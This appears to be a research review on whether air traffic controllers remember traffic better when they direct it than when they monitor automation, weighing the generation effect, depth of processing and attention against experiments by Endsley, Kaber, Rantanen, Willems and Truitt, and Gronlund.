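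Suppose TCA-483 is cleared to climb from 30,000 to 32,000 feet and climbs at 1,000 feet a minute. The controller who gave the clearance can predict that it will pass 31,000 feet after one minute and level off after two. That controller only has to check the display against this prediction, and would be surprised to see the aircraft still at 30,000 feet after a minute. A controller who is watching without knowing the plan might read 30,400, then 30,900, then 31,300 feet. Each reading replaces the one before, and the controller can't tell from any of them where the climb will end.

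Some indirect evidence supports this difference. Rantanen cites a 1971 study by Krol, who found that controllers considered it less work to control an aircraft than to monitor one. Moray attributed this to controllers being able to predict an aircraft's position from the instructions they have given it, whereas they are less certain what a pilot will do when they are only monitoring. However, Krol's finding concerns workload and does not show that the controllers remembered more. A plan can also mislead a controller who assumes that the pilot is following it.

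Now suppose that software proposes the same climb and the controller approves it, or that software sends the clearance while the controller watches. The explanations differ over what the controller will remember:

| Explanation | Controller decides | Controller approves | Controller watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation effect | The climb and the reason for it, because the controller produced both | Little more than a watcher would, because the software chose the climb | The climb, but less well |
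| Depth of processing | The climb and how it affects TWA-358, because the choice required thinking about both aircraft | The same, if the controller checks the climb against TWA-358; otherwise little | The same, if the controller works out why TCA-483 is climbing; otherwise little |
| Transfer-appropriate processing | Information in a form that helps with the next decision | Information that helps with judging proposals | Information that helps with reading the display |
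| Working memory | A plan that predicts the next few altitudes | The same plan, if the controller takes it in | Separate altitudes, unless the controller infers the plan |

The controller who approves the climb is much like Craik and Tulving's students, who answered yes-or-no questions about words they had not chosen. On the depth account, how well the controller remembers the climb depends largely on what the controller checks before approving it. Checking only that the message contains a call sign and an altitude is like checking whether a word is in capitals, while checking whether 32,000 feet will keep the aircraft clear of TWA-358 is more like judging whether a word fits a sentence.

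An experiment could separate depth from generation by making the watchers think about what each clearance means, perhaps by having them say whether it would keep TCA-483 clear of TWA-358. If depth explains the difference in memory, the watchers should later remember the climb and its purpose as well as the controllers do. On a strict generation account, the controllers should still remember them better because they chose the climb. If the experimenter instead asked which aircraft the climb was meant to avoid, the watchers would have to generate the answer, and the two explanations would be harder to tell apart.

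Existing experiments with words do not settle which result to expect. Slamecka and Graf's results with rhymes suggest that depth is not the whole reason generating works, but students in Storm and colleagues' study made up most of the difference by reading more thoroughly.

Testing the working memory account requires a different experiment, in which the watchers see the software's plan before it acts. A watcher who knows that TCA-483 will stop at 32,000 feet can predict its next few altitudes as well as the controller who chose the climb. If watchers with the plan still knew less about the traffic than controllers who made the decisions, the lack of a plan could not fully explain the loss.

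## Who first blamed passive processing, and on what evidence?

Neville Moray suggested in 1986, before the experiments on automation, that controllers partly generate the information they have to remember. This implies that they might remember less if software gave the instructions than if they made the decisions themselves.

The British researcher David Hopkin explicitly made the link to automation. Koenig (1996), in *Air Traffic Controllers Operate Successfully Without Flight Progress Strips in Study*, quotes a 1989 report in which Hopkin argued that controllers who choose to mark a flight progress strip or push it out of line as a reminder more easily remember why they did it and what the reminder was for, because they acted on their own initiative.

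Hopkin's argument is mainly about whether controllers know the reasons for actions. Suppose software highlights Flight 218 because it is about to descend through Flight 640's altitude. The controller may notice the highlight without knowing which other aircraft it concerns, but a controller who had added it would probably know. This benefit comes from choosing the action, so it also differs from the enactment effect. If a supervisor told the controller to move a strip, the hand movement would be the same, but the controller might not know the reason for it.

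These were proposals, and researchers had little evidence to test them with. Hopkin and others met in Orlando in February 1993 for a conference on situation awareness. In the proceedings, *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, Gilson, Garland and Koonce list a lack of data to support theory and a lack of agreement on measures among the main frustrations. One speaker, Lloyd Hitchcock, argued that pilots and controllers get into trouble far more often because they have the wrong picture of the situation than because they have none. If he was right, counting the facts that operators forget would miss much of the problem.

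### A navigation task with an expert system

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1993) discuss expert systems for pilots in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*. These programs recommend actions by applying rules, often drawn from human experts. Endsley and Kiris warn that if such a system resolves uncertain information by itself, the pilot may lose information about the situation and the options that would be useful later in the flight.

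In one navigation task from their 1993 experiment, participants read about a driver who was running late and could afford only four gallons of petrol. The fastest of three routes would take 2 hours 10 minutes and use 4.2 gallons, the middle one 2 hours 30 minutes and 3.2 gallons, and the slowest 3 hours 5 minutes and 3.0 gallons. A simulated expert system gave the middle route a probability of 63 per cent. Participants then chose a route themselves, so this experiment couldn't show what happens when the machine decides.

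In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system and varied how much control participants kept. They then made the expert system fail and measured how long participants took to make decisions without it. They also tested participants' situation awareness.

Participants had poorer awareness when the task was automated, and poor awareness went with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control mattered a great deal. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of cockpit design, cites the experiment as evidence that intermediate automation can make up for the awareness people lose under full automation.

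The loss was in Level 2 awareness (understanding). According to the summary in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), passive operators still had the basic facts that make up Level 1. In the example of the three routes, such an operator would know that the fastest route used 4.2 gallons but might not realize that this was more than the driver could spare. If the expert system then failed, the operator would have to start comparing the routes, which would take time.

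Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. Their use of "out of the loop" is therefore slightly unusual. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* describes a 2019 classification by Merat and colleagues, in which drivers who monitor the road without controlling the car are "on the loop", and only drivers who have stopped monitoring are "out of the loop". By that standard, participants who still knew the basic facts were probably on the loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop from an information loop and reads Endsley and Kiris as concerned mainly with the second. A person who can approve each decision is still in the control loop, even if they don't understand enough to approve it sensibly.

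### An argument by elimination

Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes of the loss, and passive processing was the one they thought best explained their results. To reach that conclusion by elimination, one has to accept the following:

1. Awareness fell because the expert system took over decisions.
2. The possible reasons are poor vigilance or complacency, changed feedback, and passive processing.
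3. Participants still knew the basic facts, so they had been watching.
4. Changes in feedback were too small to explain the loss.

The third premise matters most to the dispute over attention, because if participants had simply stopped looking at the screen, their knowledge of basic facts should have suffered too. But Level 1 scores measure attention only indirectly. They reflect what people took in, but not how long they looked at it or what else they were thinking about. Someone could read all three fuel figures while daydreaming and never compare them with the driver's four gallons. Eye-movement records would not settle this either, because daydreamers can look at the right part of the screen.

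Showing that two groups know the same amount is also harder than showing that they differ. If the Level 1 questions were easy, nearly everyone would answer them correctly, including people who had paid less attention. The evidence that Level 1 awareness stayed the same is therefore weaker than the evidence that Level 2 awareness fell.

Experimenters can rule out feedback more easily in a navigation task than in air traffic control, because they can show everyone the same routes, times and fuel figures. The fourth premise holds only to the extent that participants at every level of control saw the same information.

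#### Was it memory or understanding?

Someone who fails a Level 2 question may have understood the situation and then forgotten, or may never have understood it. The generation effect concerns only the first case. A participant who accepts an expert system's recommendation may fail because it never occurred to them that 4.2 gallons is too much.

The pattern of scores therefore fits the generation effect only in part. Everyone reads the fuel figures, so the generation effect gives no reason to expect a difference at Level 1. People who choose a route have to work out for themselves whether it fits the budget, so they should do better at Level 2. But depth of processing predicts the same pattern, because comparing a figure with a budget requires more thought about its meaning than reading it does. The simpler explanation that passive participants didn't make the comparison also predicts this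 pattern.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking participants which routes used too much petrol, first while the routes were still on the screen and again later. Passive participants who failed the first question had not understood, while those who passed it but failed the second had forgotten. A third group could read a sentence stating that the fastest route used too much petrol. If they later remembered this less well than people who had worked it out, that would be much closer to a generation effect.

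#### Could workload or trust explain it?

Kaber's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, provides some evidence against both overwork and having too little to do as explanations for the loss of awareness. Overwork is unlikely anyway, because automation usually reduces workload. Having too little to do might be a better explanation, because bored people may think less about what they see. In the dissertation's experiment, thirty people did a control task while monitoring a set of gauges. Kaber varied how the person and the computer divided the control task and how much of the time the automation ran, from none to all of it.

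The division of work affected awareness but had little influence on workload, while the share of time spent with the automation changed workload considerably but had little effect on awareness. If workload explained the loss of awareness, the two should have changed together. The small effect of time on awareness also counts against a simple version of the view that people lose awareness because they tire of watching. However, the task differed from the one in the 1995 experiment, and controllers work for much longer than participants in most laboratory studies.

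Trust is harder to rule out. A participant who trusts the expert system has little reason to check whether the driver can afford the fastest route, but may still read the figures. That would leave Level 1 awareness intact and reduce Level 2, as Endsley and Kiris found. Trust would then be the cause of passive processing, so evidence of passive processing would not rule it out.

Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the expert system was often wrong, while still letting it make the decisions. If these participants understood the situation as well as people who made the decisions themselves, giving up control would not be enough to cause the loss of awareness. If their understanding was still poor, the passive-processing explanation would be considerably stronger.

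Participants may have decided slowly after the failure because they had poor awareness, or because they had had less practice at deciding. The way a system displays its advice can also change how quickly people decide. In the 1993 experiment, both pilots and students responded fastest when the expert system described its confidence as high, medium or low, rather than showing it as a percentage, a bar or a rank, or not showing it at all. We would expect people who lack awareness to decide slowly, but slow decisions are not specific evidence of poor awareness.

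Finally, an argument by elimination works only if it considers every possible explanation. Participants who expected the expert system to continue may not have prepared to act, or they may have had no plan to help them judge which facts mattered. We could call either of these "passive processing", but the term would then cover several mechanisms, and we could not tell from evidence for it which one was at work.

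### When the machine chooses

Endsley and Kaber later reported, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), that thirty participants had better situation awareness and a lower workload when the machine selected which option to carry out. This result is difficult to reconcile with a broad passive-processing explanation, because if making decisions keeps people aware, taking this choice away should have made them less aware.

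Kaber and Endsley described what appears to be the same experiment in 1997. Students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move at different speeds towards the centre of a display. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy for choosing among them. The person and the computer shared the work in ten ways:

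| Level of automation | Who generates options | Who selects one | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
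| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Under supervisory control the person and the computer both monitor the displays, while under full automation only the computer does.

The students completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, handing control to the student for a minute each time. The other two trials stopped three times for freeze probes covering all three levels of awareness. If each trial used a single level of automation, each level of automation had only six awareness trials on average. Because the failures and the freeze probes came in separate trials, the experiment could not directly show that a student who lost awareness at a particular moment then coped badly with a failure.

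While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. But Endsley and Kaber found that when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. This fits a lack of practice better than it fits forgotten decisions, because under batch processing, for instance, students still generated and selected every option.

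Students also dealt with fewer boxes when they and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone. Kaber and Endsley suggested that involving people in generating strategies may have overloaded them. That can't be the full explanation, since students who generated all the strategies themselves did better. Perhaps the extra work came from considering the computer's suggestions alongside their own.

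#### Can the generation effect survive this result?

A strict generation account is consistent with some of these findings. On that account, the memory benefit would come from producing options rather than selecting them from a computer's list, so handing over the selection need not remove much of it. Under automated decision making, the person still helps to generate the options. Kaber and Endsley measured performance by how many boxes the students dealt with, so the poor performance under joint generation is not direct evidence about memory. Students could have remembered their options well and still run out of time.

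The improvement in awareness is harder to explain. Choosing may have taken up attention that students could otherwise have used to follow the boxes. The lower workload is consistent with this, although Kaber's dissertation suggests that workload and awareness do not always go together. Alternatively, the freeze probes may have mainly tested things the students had not generated, such as the movement of the boxes. The generation effect would then have little bearing on the scores, but it also could not explain a loss of such information when one does occur.

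Endsley and Kaber's result also differs from the general trend. Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, cited in *User Centered Design (VII)*, found that people's situation awareness and manual skill declined as automation increased, even though performance improved and workload fell. The trend does not show which part of the work people need to keep, because more automated systems often take over several parts at once.

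Comparing automated decision making with supervisory control would test the generation account better. The computer selects and carries out the options in both, but people help to generate them only under automated decision making. If generating options improves memory, people should remember more about the options and the reasons for them in that condition. If the effort of generating them leaves less attention for the display, the same people might do worse on questions about where the boxes are now.

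## Do controllers who direct traffic remember it better than controllers who watch?

In two experiments with simulated air traffic, the same people directed aircraft in some sessions and watched them in others, and then took a memory test. In both experiments, people remembered somewhat more when they had been directing, but directing did not improve their answers about what the aircraft would do next. Eye movements recorded in one of the experiments gave little sign that the watchers had stopped looking at the traffic.

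### A memory test for student controllers

For a master's thesis, Rantanen tested 21 students taking air traffic control courses at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. Each student handled arrivals and departures at a simulated Daytona Beach airport in two sessions, five days apart. In the manual session, the students told arriving aircraft where to turn, when to descend and how fast to fly, and sent departing aircraft towards their routes. In the automated session, the aircraft followed published routes by themselves, and the students watched for any that strayed. They still spoke to the pilots, gave arriving aircraft permission to start their approach and passed flights on to the next controller, so they were not completely passive.

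Each half-hour scenario involved 19 aircraft. After about 20 minutes, with roughly ten aircraft on the display, the experimenters paused the simulation, and the students turned their backs to the radar and the flight progress strips. They marked each aircraft's position on a paper map and filled in its call sign, type, route, altitude, speed, heading and cleared altitude (the altitude it had permission to fly to). They then predicted the same details for two minutes later on a second map.

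Rantanen could score only four of these items, counting a position as correct if it was within five nautical miles, an altitude within 1,000 feet, a heading within ten degrees and a speed within ten knots. Across the four, the students scored 37.3 per cent for traffic they had directed and 31.1 per cent for traffic they had watched. A student with ten aircraft would have 40 facts to recall, so the difference is two or three facts. It was only just statistically significant, and the text and appendix of the thesis give slightly different test statistics for it.

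Heading was the only single item for which memory differed reliably. The students gave the correct heading for 20.4 per cent of the aircraft they had directed and 9.5 per cent of those they had watched. Memory for position and speed hardly differed. In both sessions, the students placed aircraft an average of about four miles from their true positions, which is about a minute's flying at 250 knots.

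The result for headings fits the generation effect, because students directing arrivals had to choose headings for them. But they also chose speeds, which they remembered no better than the watchers did. Another possible reason for the heading result is that aircraft on the published routes turned without any instruction, so a watcher had to know an aircraft's route and its position along that route to know its heading. The students had practised with these routes only once.

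Cleared altitudes would have been a better test of the generation effect, since controllers choose them and they stay true for several minutes. The students wrote them down, but Rantanen could not check them because the people playing the pilots had not recorded the correct ones.

### Was the test too hard?

Rantanen thinks a floor effect may have hidden other differences. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that nearly everyone scores close to the minimum, which leaves little room for one group to do worse than another. The students had to write down about 80 facts, eight for each of about ten aircraft. Many left blanks, even though the experimenter repeatedly encouraged them to guess.

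A floor effect doesn't explain the position results very well. The students marked most of the aircraft, and they placed 57 per cent of these within five miles of the right place after directing traffic, compared with 58 per cent after watching. These scores are well above the minimum, so a large difference should have been visible. Scores for headings were much lower, yet they showed the clearest difference.

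The blanks cause another problem, because a student who left one may have forgotten the answer or given up. The number of blanks seems to have depended partly on whether students expected the test. The group that watched first gave an altitude for 60 per cent of the aircraft, then for 81 per cent when they directed traffic five days later. The group that directed first gave an altitude for 58 per cent, then for 60 per cent when they watched. Only the first test was a surprise, so some of the first group's increase probably came from expecting the second test.

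Rantanen concluded from the two groups' similar overall scores that expecting the test made no difference. But each group took one surprise test and one that they could anticipate, so we would expect similar overall scores even if expecting the test helped. The groups did the sessions in opposite orders, though, so any such benefit should roughly cancel out when we compare directing with watching.

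#### Watchers who stayed alert

Most of the students rated their workload as equally high in both sessions, even though they had much less to do when watching. Rantanen suggests that they didn't trust the automated routes and stayed alert for conflicts. Four professional controllers who tried the scenarios in a pilot study had to restrain themselves from taking over.

If the watchers were still deciding what they would tell each aircraft to do, they might have kept much of the benefit of generating, even though they didn't act on those decisions. The experiment would then underestimate what operators lose once they trust a system. The watchers' alertness also makes boredom an unlikely reason for the loss that Rantanen found.

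Neither the professionals' recall nor their predictions differed reliably between directing and watching traffic. But the pilot study had only four people, so it could have detected only a very large difference.

#### Why didn't directing improve predictions?

The students scored about the same on predictions in both sessions. Rantanen had expected directing to help most with predictions, because controllers who have planned the traffic should know what it will do next. But the students could look at their first map while they filled in the second, and the two maps together took about ten minutes. Rantanen therefore thinks they worked out their predictions by reasoning, and that little of the picture they had held in mind remained by then.

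The scoring may also have favoured the watchers. The experimenters ran the simulation for another two minutes after the test to find out the correct answers. The automated aircraft continued along their published routes. In the manual session, the students went back to directing, so a student whose predictions accurately reflected a clear plan could still have lost marks by changing the plan.

### Experienced controllers in light and heavy traffic

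Willems and Truitt tested 16 controllers, fully qualified for nine years on average, from 12 American control centres. At the time, the FAA was planning to give airlines and pilots more freedom to choose their routes, under a proposal called Free Flight. In its most advanced form, pilots would keep their own aircraft apart while controllers monitored them. Willems and Truitt cite Slamecka and Graf's experiments with word pairs among their reasons for thinking that controllers might remember less in this role.

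The controllers learned a fictional sector in four practice sessions. They then worked four half-hour scenarios, directing traffic in two and watching it in two. One scenario of each kind had light traffic, with a new aircraft about every two minutes, and the other had heavy traffic, with one every minute. While watching, the controllers did not talk to the pilots, and the aircraft avoided each other without their help.

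An experimenter telephoned the controllers six times in each scenario with real-time probes, three questions about the present and three about the future. At the end of the scenario, the labels that identified the aircraft moved to the bottom of the screen, and the controllers had to put each one back beside the right aircraft. The aircraft stayed visible, so this test measured whether controllers remembered which aircraft was which, whereas Rantanen's students had to remember where the aircraft were. Unlike the students in their first session, the controllers knew a memory test was coming.

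| Measure | Effect of watching instead of directing |
|---|---|
| Labels placed correctly | Fewer, with no reliable sign that the gap depended on traffic |
| Time to answer questions about the present | About twice as long in heavy traffic, no reliable change in light traffic |
| Time to answer questions about the future | No reliable change |
| Time to pick up the telephone | Shorter in heavy traffic, no reliable change in light traffic |
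| Workload, as controllers rated it every five minutes | Lower |
| Number and length of fixations (pauses of the eye) overall | No reliable change |
| Order in which controllers looked at things on the radar | More predictable in heavy traffic, no reliable change in light traffic |
| Controllers' ratings of their overall awareness | No reliable change |

In heavy traffic, the controllers who watched picked up the telephone sooner than the controllers who directed traffic, but then took longer to answer questions about the current situation. The faster pickup shows that they were not too busy to answer, and they also rated their workload lower. These results count against the idea that automation improves awareness simply by giving people less to do.

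Each of the 16 controllers answered three questions of each type in a scenario, and the analysis of answer times seems to treat the resulting 48 answers as if they came from 48 different people. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so this overstates how certain the result is. The analysis of the memory test doesn't have this problem.

### Where the controllers looked

If the watchers knew less because their attention had drifted, we would expect to see signs of it in their eyes. Willems and Truitt describe a 1994 study in which Stern and colleagues asked people to watch a simple radar display for problems. Over time, the participants' blinking changed, their eyes jumped between points less often, and each fixation lasted longer. Stern and colleagues took these changes as evidence of declining attention.

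Willems and Truitt used a head-mounted eye tracker to look for similar differences. They found no reliable difference between directing and watching in how many fixations the controllers made, how long these lasted overall or how often the controllers blinked. In every condition, the controllers looked mostly at the radar and the flight progress strips. On the radar, they looked mostly at the aircraft and their labels, for about half a second at a time.

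This evidence has some weaknesses. Willems and Truitt found a reliable difference between directing and watching when they analysed blinking and pupil size together, but no single measure differed reliably. They also contradict themselves about how long controllers looked at items on the radar, reporting longer fixations during watching in their results section but shorter ones in their discussion. If the results section is right, the watchers may have been reading the labels more thoroughly, or their attention may have declined in the way Stern and colleagues described.

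The clearest change was in the order in which controllers looked at things. Willems and Truitt calculated how well the item a controller was looking at predicted the next one. In heavy traffic, the order was more predictable when controllers were watching than when they were directing it. Willems and Truitt suspect that controllers directing traffic look for whatever they need for their next decision, while those only watching respond more to what happens on the display.

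### Does this pattern favour memory or attention?

Controllers made about as many fixations when watching traffic as when directing it, but they placed fewer labels correctly when watching, as a memory explanation predicts. This makes it difficult to argue that they knew less because they hadn't looked.

However, controllers can daydream while looking at the right part of the display. The scenarios were also short. Willems and Truitt acknowledge that half an hour may not be enough to change scanning habits that controllers have practised for years, and that the vigilance decrement often takes much longer to appear, such as two hours. Their results are therefore weak evidence about attention near the end of a long shift. Complacency might also take time to develop.

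The change in scanning order suggests a different explanation, based on attention. Watchers may look at the traffic as much as before but be worse at choosing what to look at next. This would fit their slow answers, since both the slow answers and the change in scanning appeared only in heavy traffic. It explains the memory test less well, because the watchers' disadvantage there did not depend reliably on traffic, and their scanning order had not changed in light traffic. But the analysis of the memory test seems to have included only 13 controllers, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in that disadvantage between light and heavy traffic.

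Poor memory could have slowed the controllers' answers even though they could see the display and didn't need to recall any altitude. To say whether USA335 is higher than TWA790, a controller first has to find both aircraft. Controllers who don't remember roughly where the aircraft are have to search for them, which takes longer when there are more aircraft on the display.

#### What were the watchers missing?

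Willems and Truitt think that controllers process traffic more deeply when they direct it. The watchers knew that any plan they made would match what the pilots did only by chance, so they had little reason to make one. This explanation relies on depth of processing and having a plan, rather than on the generation effect.

Controllers answered questions about the future as quickly when they were watching as when they were directing, although these questions should have given watchers the most trouble if the lack of a plan were the main problem. The future may have been easy to predict in these scenarios, because the aircraft had flight plans and the controllers could consult the strips. Three questions per scenario may also have been too few to reveal a difference. But Rantanen's students were no better at predictions after directing either, so neither experiment supports the idea that making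 a plan helps controllers predict what traffic will do.

Talking to pilots could also explain the result of the memory test. A controller who directs an aircraft says its call sign with each instruction and hears the pilot repeat it. The test required controllers to match call signs to aircraft, so these exchanges gave the controllers who directed traffic practice that the watchers didn't get. Rantanen's students spoke to pilots in both sessions and remembered positions equally well in each, but their memory test was too different from this one for the comparison to be strong evidence.

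Slamecka and Graf had everyone say the words aloud, so speaking could not explain the difference in memory. An experimenter could do the same with controllers by having the watchers read the software's instructions to the pilots. If the watchers then remembered the aircraft as well as controllers who had chosen the instructions, the benefit would come from speaking and listening. If the watchers still remembered less, the decision itself would be a more likely cause.

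#### A loss that controllers didn't notice

The controllers rated their awareness of current positions, future positions and possible conflicts lower in heavy traffic than in light traffic, so they could report a decline when they noticed one. But none of these ratings was reliably lower when they had watched traffic than when they had directed it. A controller who noticed the decline while watching could check the display more carefully or ask a colleague for a briefing, but these controllers had no reason to do either.

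This finding doesn't clearly favour a memory explanation over an attention one. People would probably have known if they had deliberately stopped following the traffic, so that seems unlikely. But people often don't notice their minds wandering, and they may also not realise that they have forgotten an aircraft.

### Spotting conflicts

In a study of conflict detection and workload, Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) had controllers either direct or monitor the same simulated traffic, at moderate and high density. According to a set of research notes, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, monitoring and heavy traffic each made performance worse. This is consistent with the other two experiments, in which watching was also worse than directing, but it is weaker evidence about memory because the display shows the aircraft in a conflict, so a controller can miss the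 conflict without having forgotten anything.

Rantanen describes a 1979 experiment in which Wickens and Kessel found that people who controlled a tracking task by hand detected faults better than people who monitored an automatic version. Wickens and Kessel suggested that the feel of the controls gave the first group extra information, and that the second group's attention wandered. They also argued that people who act on a system can distinguish the effects of their own actions from outside disturbances, and so understand better how the system behaves. None of these explanations requires people to remember particular decisions.

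### How large is the difference?

The six-point gap in Rantanen's experiment is smaller than the average ten-point gain from generating items rather than reading them when the two are in separate lists. The comparison is rough, because recalling an aircraft's speed to within ten knots is very different from recalling a word. The watchers may also have been unusually alert.

Calculations from the published test statistics suggest that about seven in ten of Rantanen's students and three in four of Willems and Truitt's controllers would remember more after directing traffic than after watching it. If directing made no difference, half would. The calculations assume that the differences between people follow a bell curve. Each estimate is based on fewer than twenty people, so the true proportions could be considerably higher or lower.

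The amount of traffic had a clearer effect on memory than the controller's role did. In Willems and Truitt's experiment, doubling the arrival rate of aircraft reduced the number of labels that controllers placed correctly more consistently than taking away control did. Rantanen warns that automation is likely to increase traffic, because one of its purposes is to let each controller handle more aircraft. Controllers who move to monitoring might therefore lose more awareness of the traffic because of the extra aircraft than because of the change of role.

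The generation effect should most improve controllers' memory for their own decisions, but neither experiment measured this. Rantanen had to discard the data on cleared altitudes, and Willems and Truitt asked controllers only to match labels to aircraft.

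## Does handling an aircraft more, or writing about it, improve memory for it?

If making decisions about an aircraft helps a controller remember it, controllers should best remember the aircraft they handled most. Researchers can test this by comparing how well the same person remembers different aircraft they directed in the same session. Every participant directs aircraft rather than just watching, so boredom and trust in automation can't explain the result.

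In 1988, Means and colleagues compared how well three controllers remembered aircraft they had handled more and aircraft they had handled less. These were the same controllers who could place most aircraft on a map but could seldom recall a speed. According to Gronlund and colleagues, they recalled twice as much about "hot" aircraft, which they had controlled a great deal, as about "cold" ones. They also remembered an aircraft's route better if they had given it headings to fly.

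The generation effect would explain both findings, but so would the danger of a collision. An aircraft on course to meet another needs more instructions than one crossing the sector alone, and a controller has good reason to remember it regardless of how many it receives. The controllers in Means and colleagues' study chose which aircraft to handle, so we can't tell whether handling improved their memory or they handled and remembered the same important aircraft.

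### One request or three

Gronlund and colleagues tried to separate the two by scripting how often some pilots called. Eighteen controllers, all instructors at the FAA's academy, directed simulated traffic in two half-hour scenarios, with about 13 aircraft on the display at a time. Some pilots asked for a new altitude either once or three times, for example 10,000 feet, then 12,000, then 12,500 to get above a layer of cloud. Other pilots sent one or three messages that required no instruction, such as a report of rough air. Some other aircraft were on course to come too close to one another, and the controllers had to decide how to keep them apart.

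About every ten minutes, the experimenters paused the simulation and turned the controllers away from their displays. The controllers marked the aircraft on a blank map and then answered questions about particular flights. For a climbing aircraft, they usually had to give the altitude it was climbing to. The experiment therefore tested memory for cleared altitudes, which Rantanen had been unable to score.

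| What happened to the aircraft | Altitudes recalled correctly (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The pilot asked for a new altitude once | 72 |
| The pilot asked for a new altitude three times | 66 |
| The pilot sent one message | 83 |
| The pilot sent three messages | 83 |
| The aircraft was in conflict with another | 80 |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. Gronlund and colleagues also give an overall figure of 71 per cent, which is lower than expected from these five numbers, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Time in the sector also made no apparent difference. Controllers recalled altitudes equally well for aircraft whose pilots had sent three messages and those whose pilots had sent one, although the first group had been in the sector for an average of 14 minutes and the second for 6.

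Controllers who had approved three altitudes for the same aircraft rarely confused the latest with an earlier one. Only one wrong answer in the whole experiment was an earlier altitude. By contrast, out-of-date answers were common in Venturino's experiment with fire engines. Controllers may be better at discarding old information, at least about altitudes.

Memory for position seems to need even less handling. In the second scenario, Gronlund and colleagues gave the controllers a surprise map test 30 seconds after they took over the sector. The controllers recalled 95 per cent of the aircraft, though there were only about five, and placed them about as accurately as in later tests. The previous controller had briefed them, but they had barely had time to give an instruction. This may be why Rantanen's students remembered positions equally well whether they had directed the traffic or watched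 it.

In one respect, controllers had better memory for aircraft they were in radio contact with. On the later maps, they recalled 93 per cent of these aircraft and 79 per cent of the others. But the others had either not yet entered the sector or already passed to the next controller, so they mattered less.

### Does approving a request count as generating?

When a pilot asks for 12,000 feet, the pilot supplies the altitude, and the controller decides whether it is safe and gives permission. On a strict generation account, approving the request shouldn't help the controller remember the altitude, just as Slamecka and Graf's students gained no generation benefit from saying a word already on the card. The result for pilots' requests is therefore consistent with the generation effect but does little to test it.

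The result is harder to reconcile with depth of processing. A controller has to check a request against the surrounding traffic, which should take more thought than hearing that the air is rough. Gronlund and colleagues had considered that this extra thought might improve memory, but controllers recalled altitudes slightly less often after requests than after messages. When a pilot made only one request, the controller approved it shortly before the pause but still got the altitude wrong more than a quarter of the time.

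A controller who approves proposals from software does something very similar. These results suggest that approving an instruction, even after checking it, doesn't ensure the controller will remember what it was.

The conflicting aircraft are a better test of the generation effect because no pilot told the controllers which altitudes to use. Half of these aircraft were in conflict because of their altitudes, and the rest for other reasons, such as a faster aircraft overtaking a slower one on the way to the same airport. Controllers recalled 83 per cent of the altitudes in the first group and 76 per cent in the second, but the difference was not reliable.

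The number of altitude changes seemed to have opposite effects on recall, depending on whether altitude caused the conflict. When it did, controllers remembered the altitude better the more often they had changed it. They recalled it every time after making three changes, compared with 66 per cent of the time when a pilot had requested three. When altitude was not the cause, their recall fell sharply after more than two changes.

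Controllers presumably chose the altitudes in both kinds of conflict, so choosing alone can't explain this pattern. The reason for the choice seems to matter too. A controller who changes an altitude to solve an altitude conflict has to relate the new altitude to the other aircraft's, which might make it easier to remember. However, the comparison with pilots' requests involved only eight controllers, and Gronlund and colleagues seem to have noticed the pattern in their results rather than set out to test it.

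Experimenters could test this properly by arranging the traffic so that only one altitude is free. In one version, the pilot would ask for that altitude. In the other, the pilot would ask only to climb, and the controller would have to find the free altitude. All the controllers would then issue the same instruction, just as all of Slamecka and Graf's students studied the same words. If controllers remembered the altitude better when they had found it themselves, that would be good evidence for a generation effect in air traffic control.

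### Important aircraft

In a second experiment, Gronlund and colleagues tested 14 controllers, six of whom had taken part in the first. Each worked through ten scenarios, averaging about seven minutes, in which several aircraft had to form a line with safe gaps between them. The controllers then answered questions about three pairs of aircraft. One pair was in conflict, another might come into conflict later, and the third was close together but not in conflict.

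The controllers changed the altitudes of aircraft in conflict more often than those of other aircraft, but they didn't remember these altitudes any better. They gave the right altitude for 69 per cent of the aircraft in conflict, 67 per cent of those that might conflict later, and 66 per cent of the rest. But even the aircraft in conflict received an average of only 0.72 altitude changes each, so at least a quarter of them received none. This makes the comparison a weak test of whether controllers remember altitudes they have chosen.

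The controllers did become more familiar with the call signs of the aircraft they handled most. When they had to pick out the call signs of displayed aircraft from a list that included false ones, they did best with the aircraft in conflict. Talking to the pilots may have produced this benefit, as it may have for Willems and Truitt's controllers.

Gronlund and colleagues suspected that some aircraft in the third pair still mattered to the controllers because they had been in conflict with other traffic earlier. In *Aircraft Importance and Its Relevance to Situation Awareness*, Gronlund, Ohrt and colleagues (1998) therefore used aircraft that would never conflict with anything as the comparison for aircraft that were or would be in conflict. The eleven controllers recalled the altitudes of two level aircraft on a collision course better than those of aircraft that would never conflict. They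 also recalled altitudes better for pairs that would not meet for about another ten minutes. These aircraft had typically only just entered the sector, so the controllers had had little time to handle them.

Gronlund and colleagues concluded that Means and colleagues' "hot" aircraft were easier to remember because they were important, not because of the number of instructions they received. On this view, controllers use their excellent memory for position to decide which aircraft might conflict, and then try to remember the altitudes of those aircraft. This explanation depends on what controllers choose to remember, so someone who only watches but still worries about conflicts might remember the important altitudes as well as a controller does.

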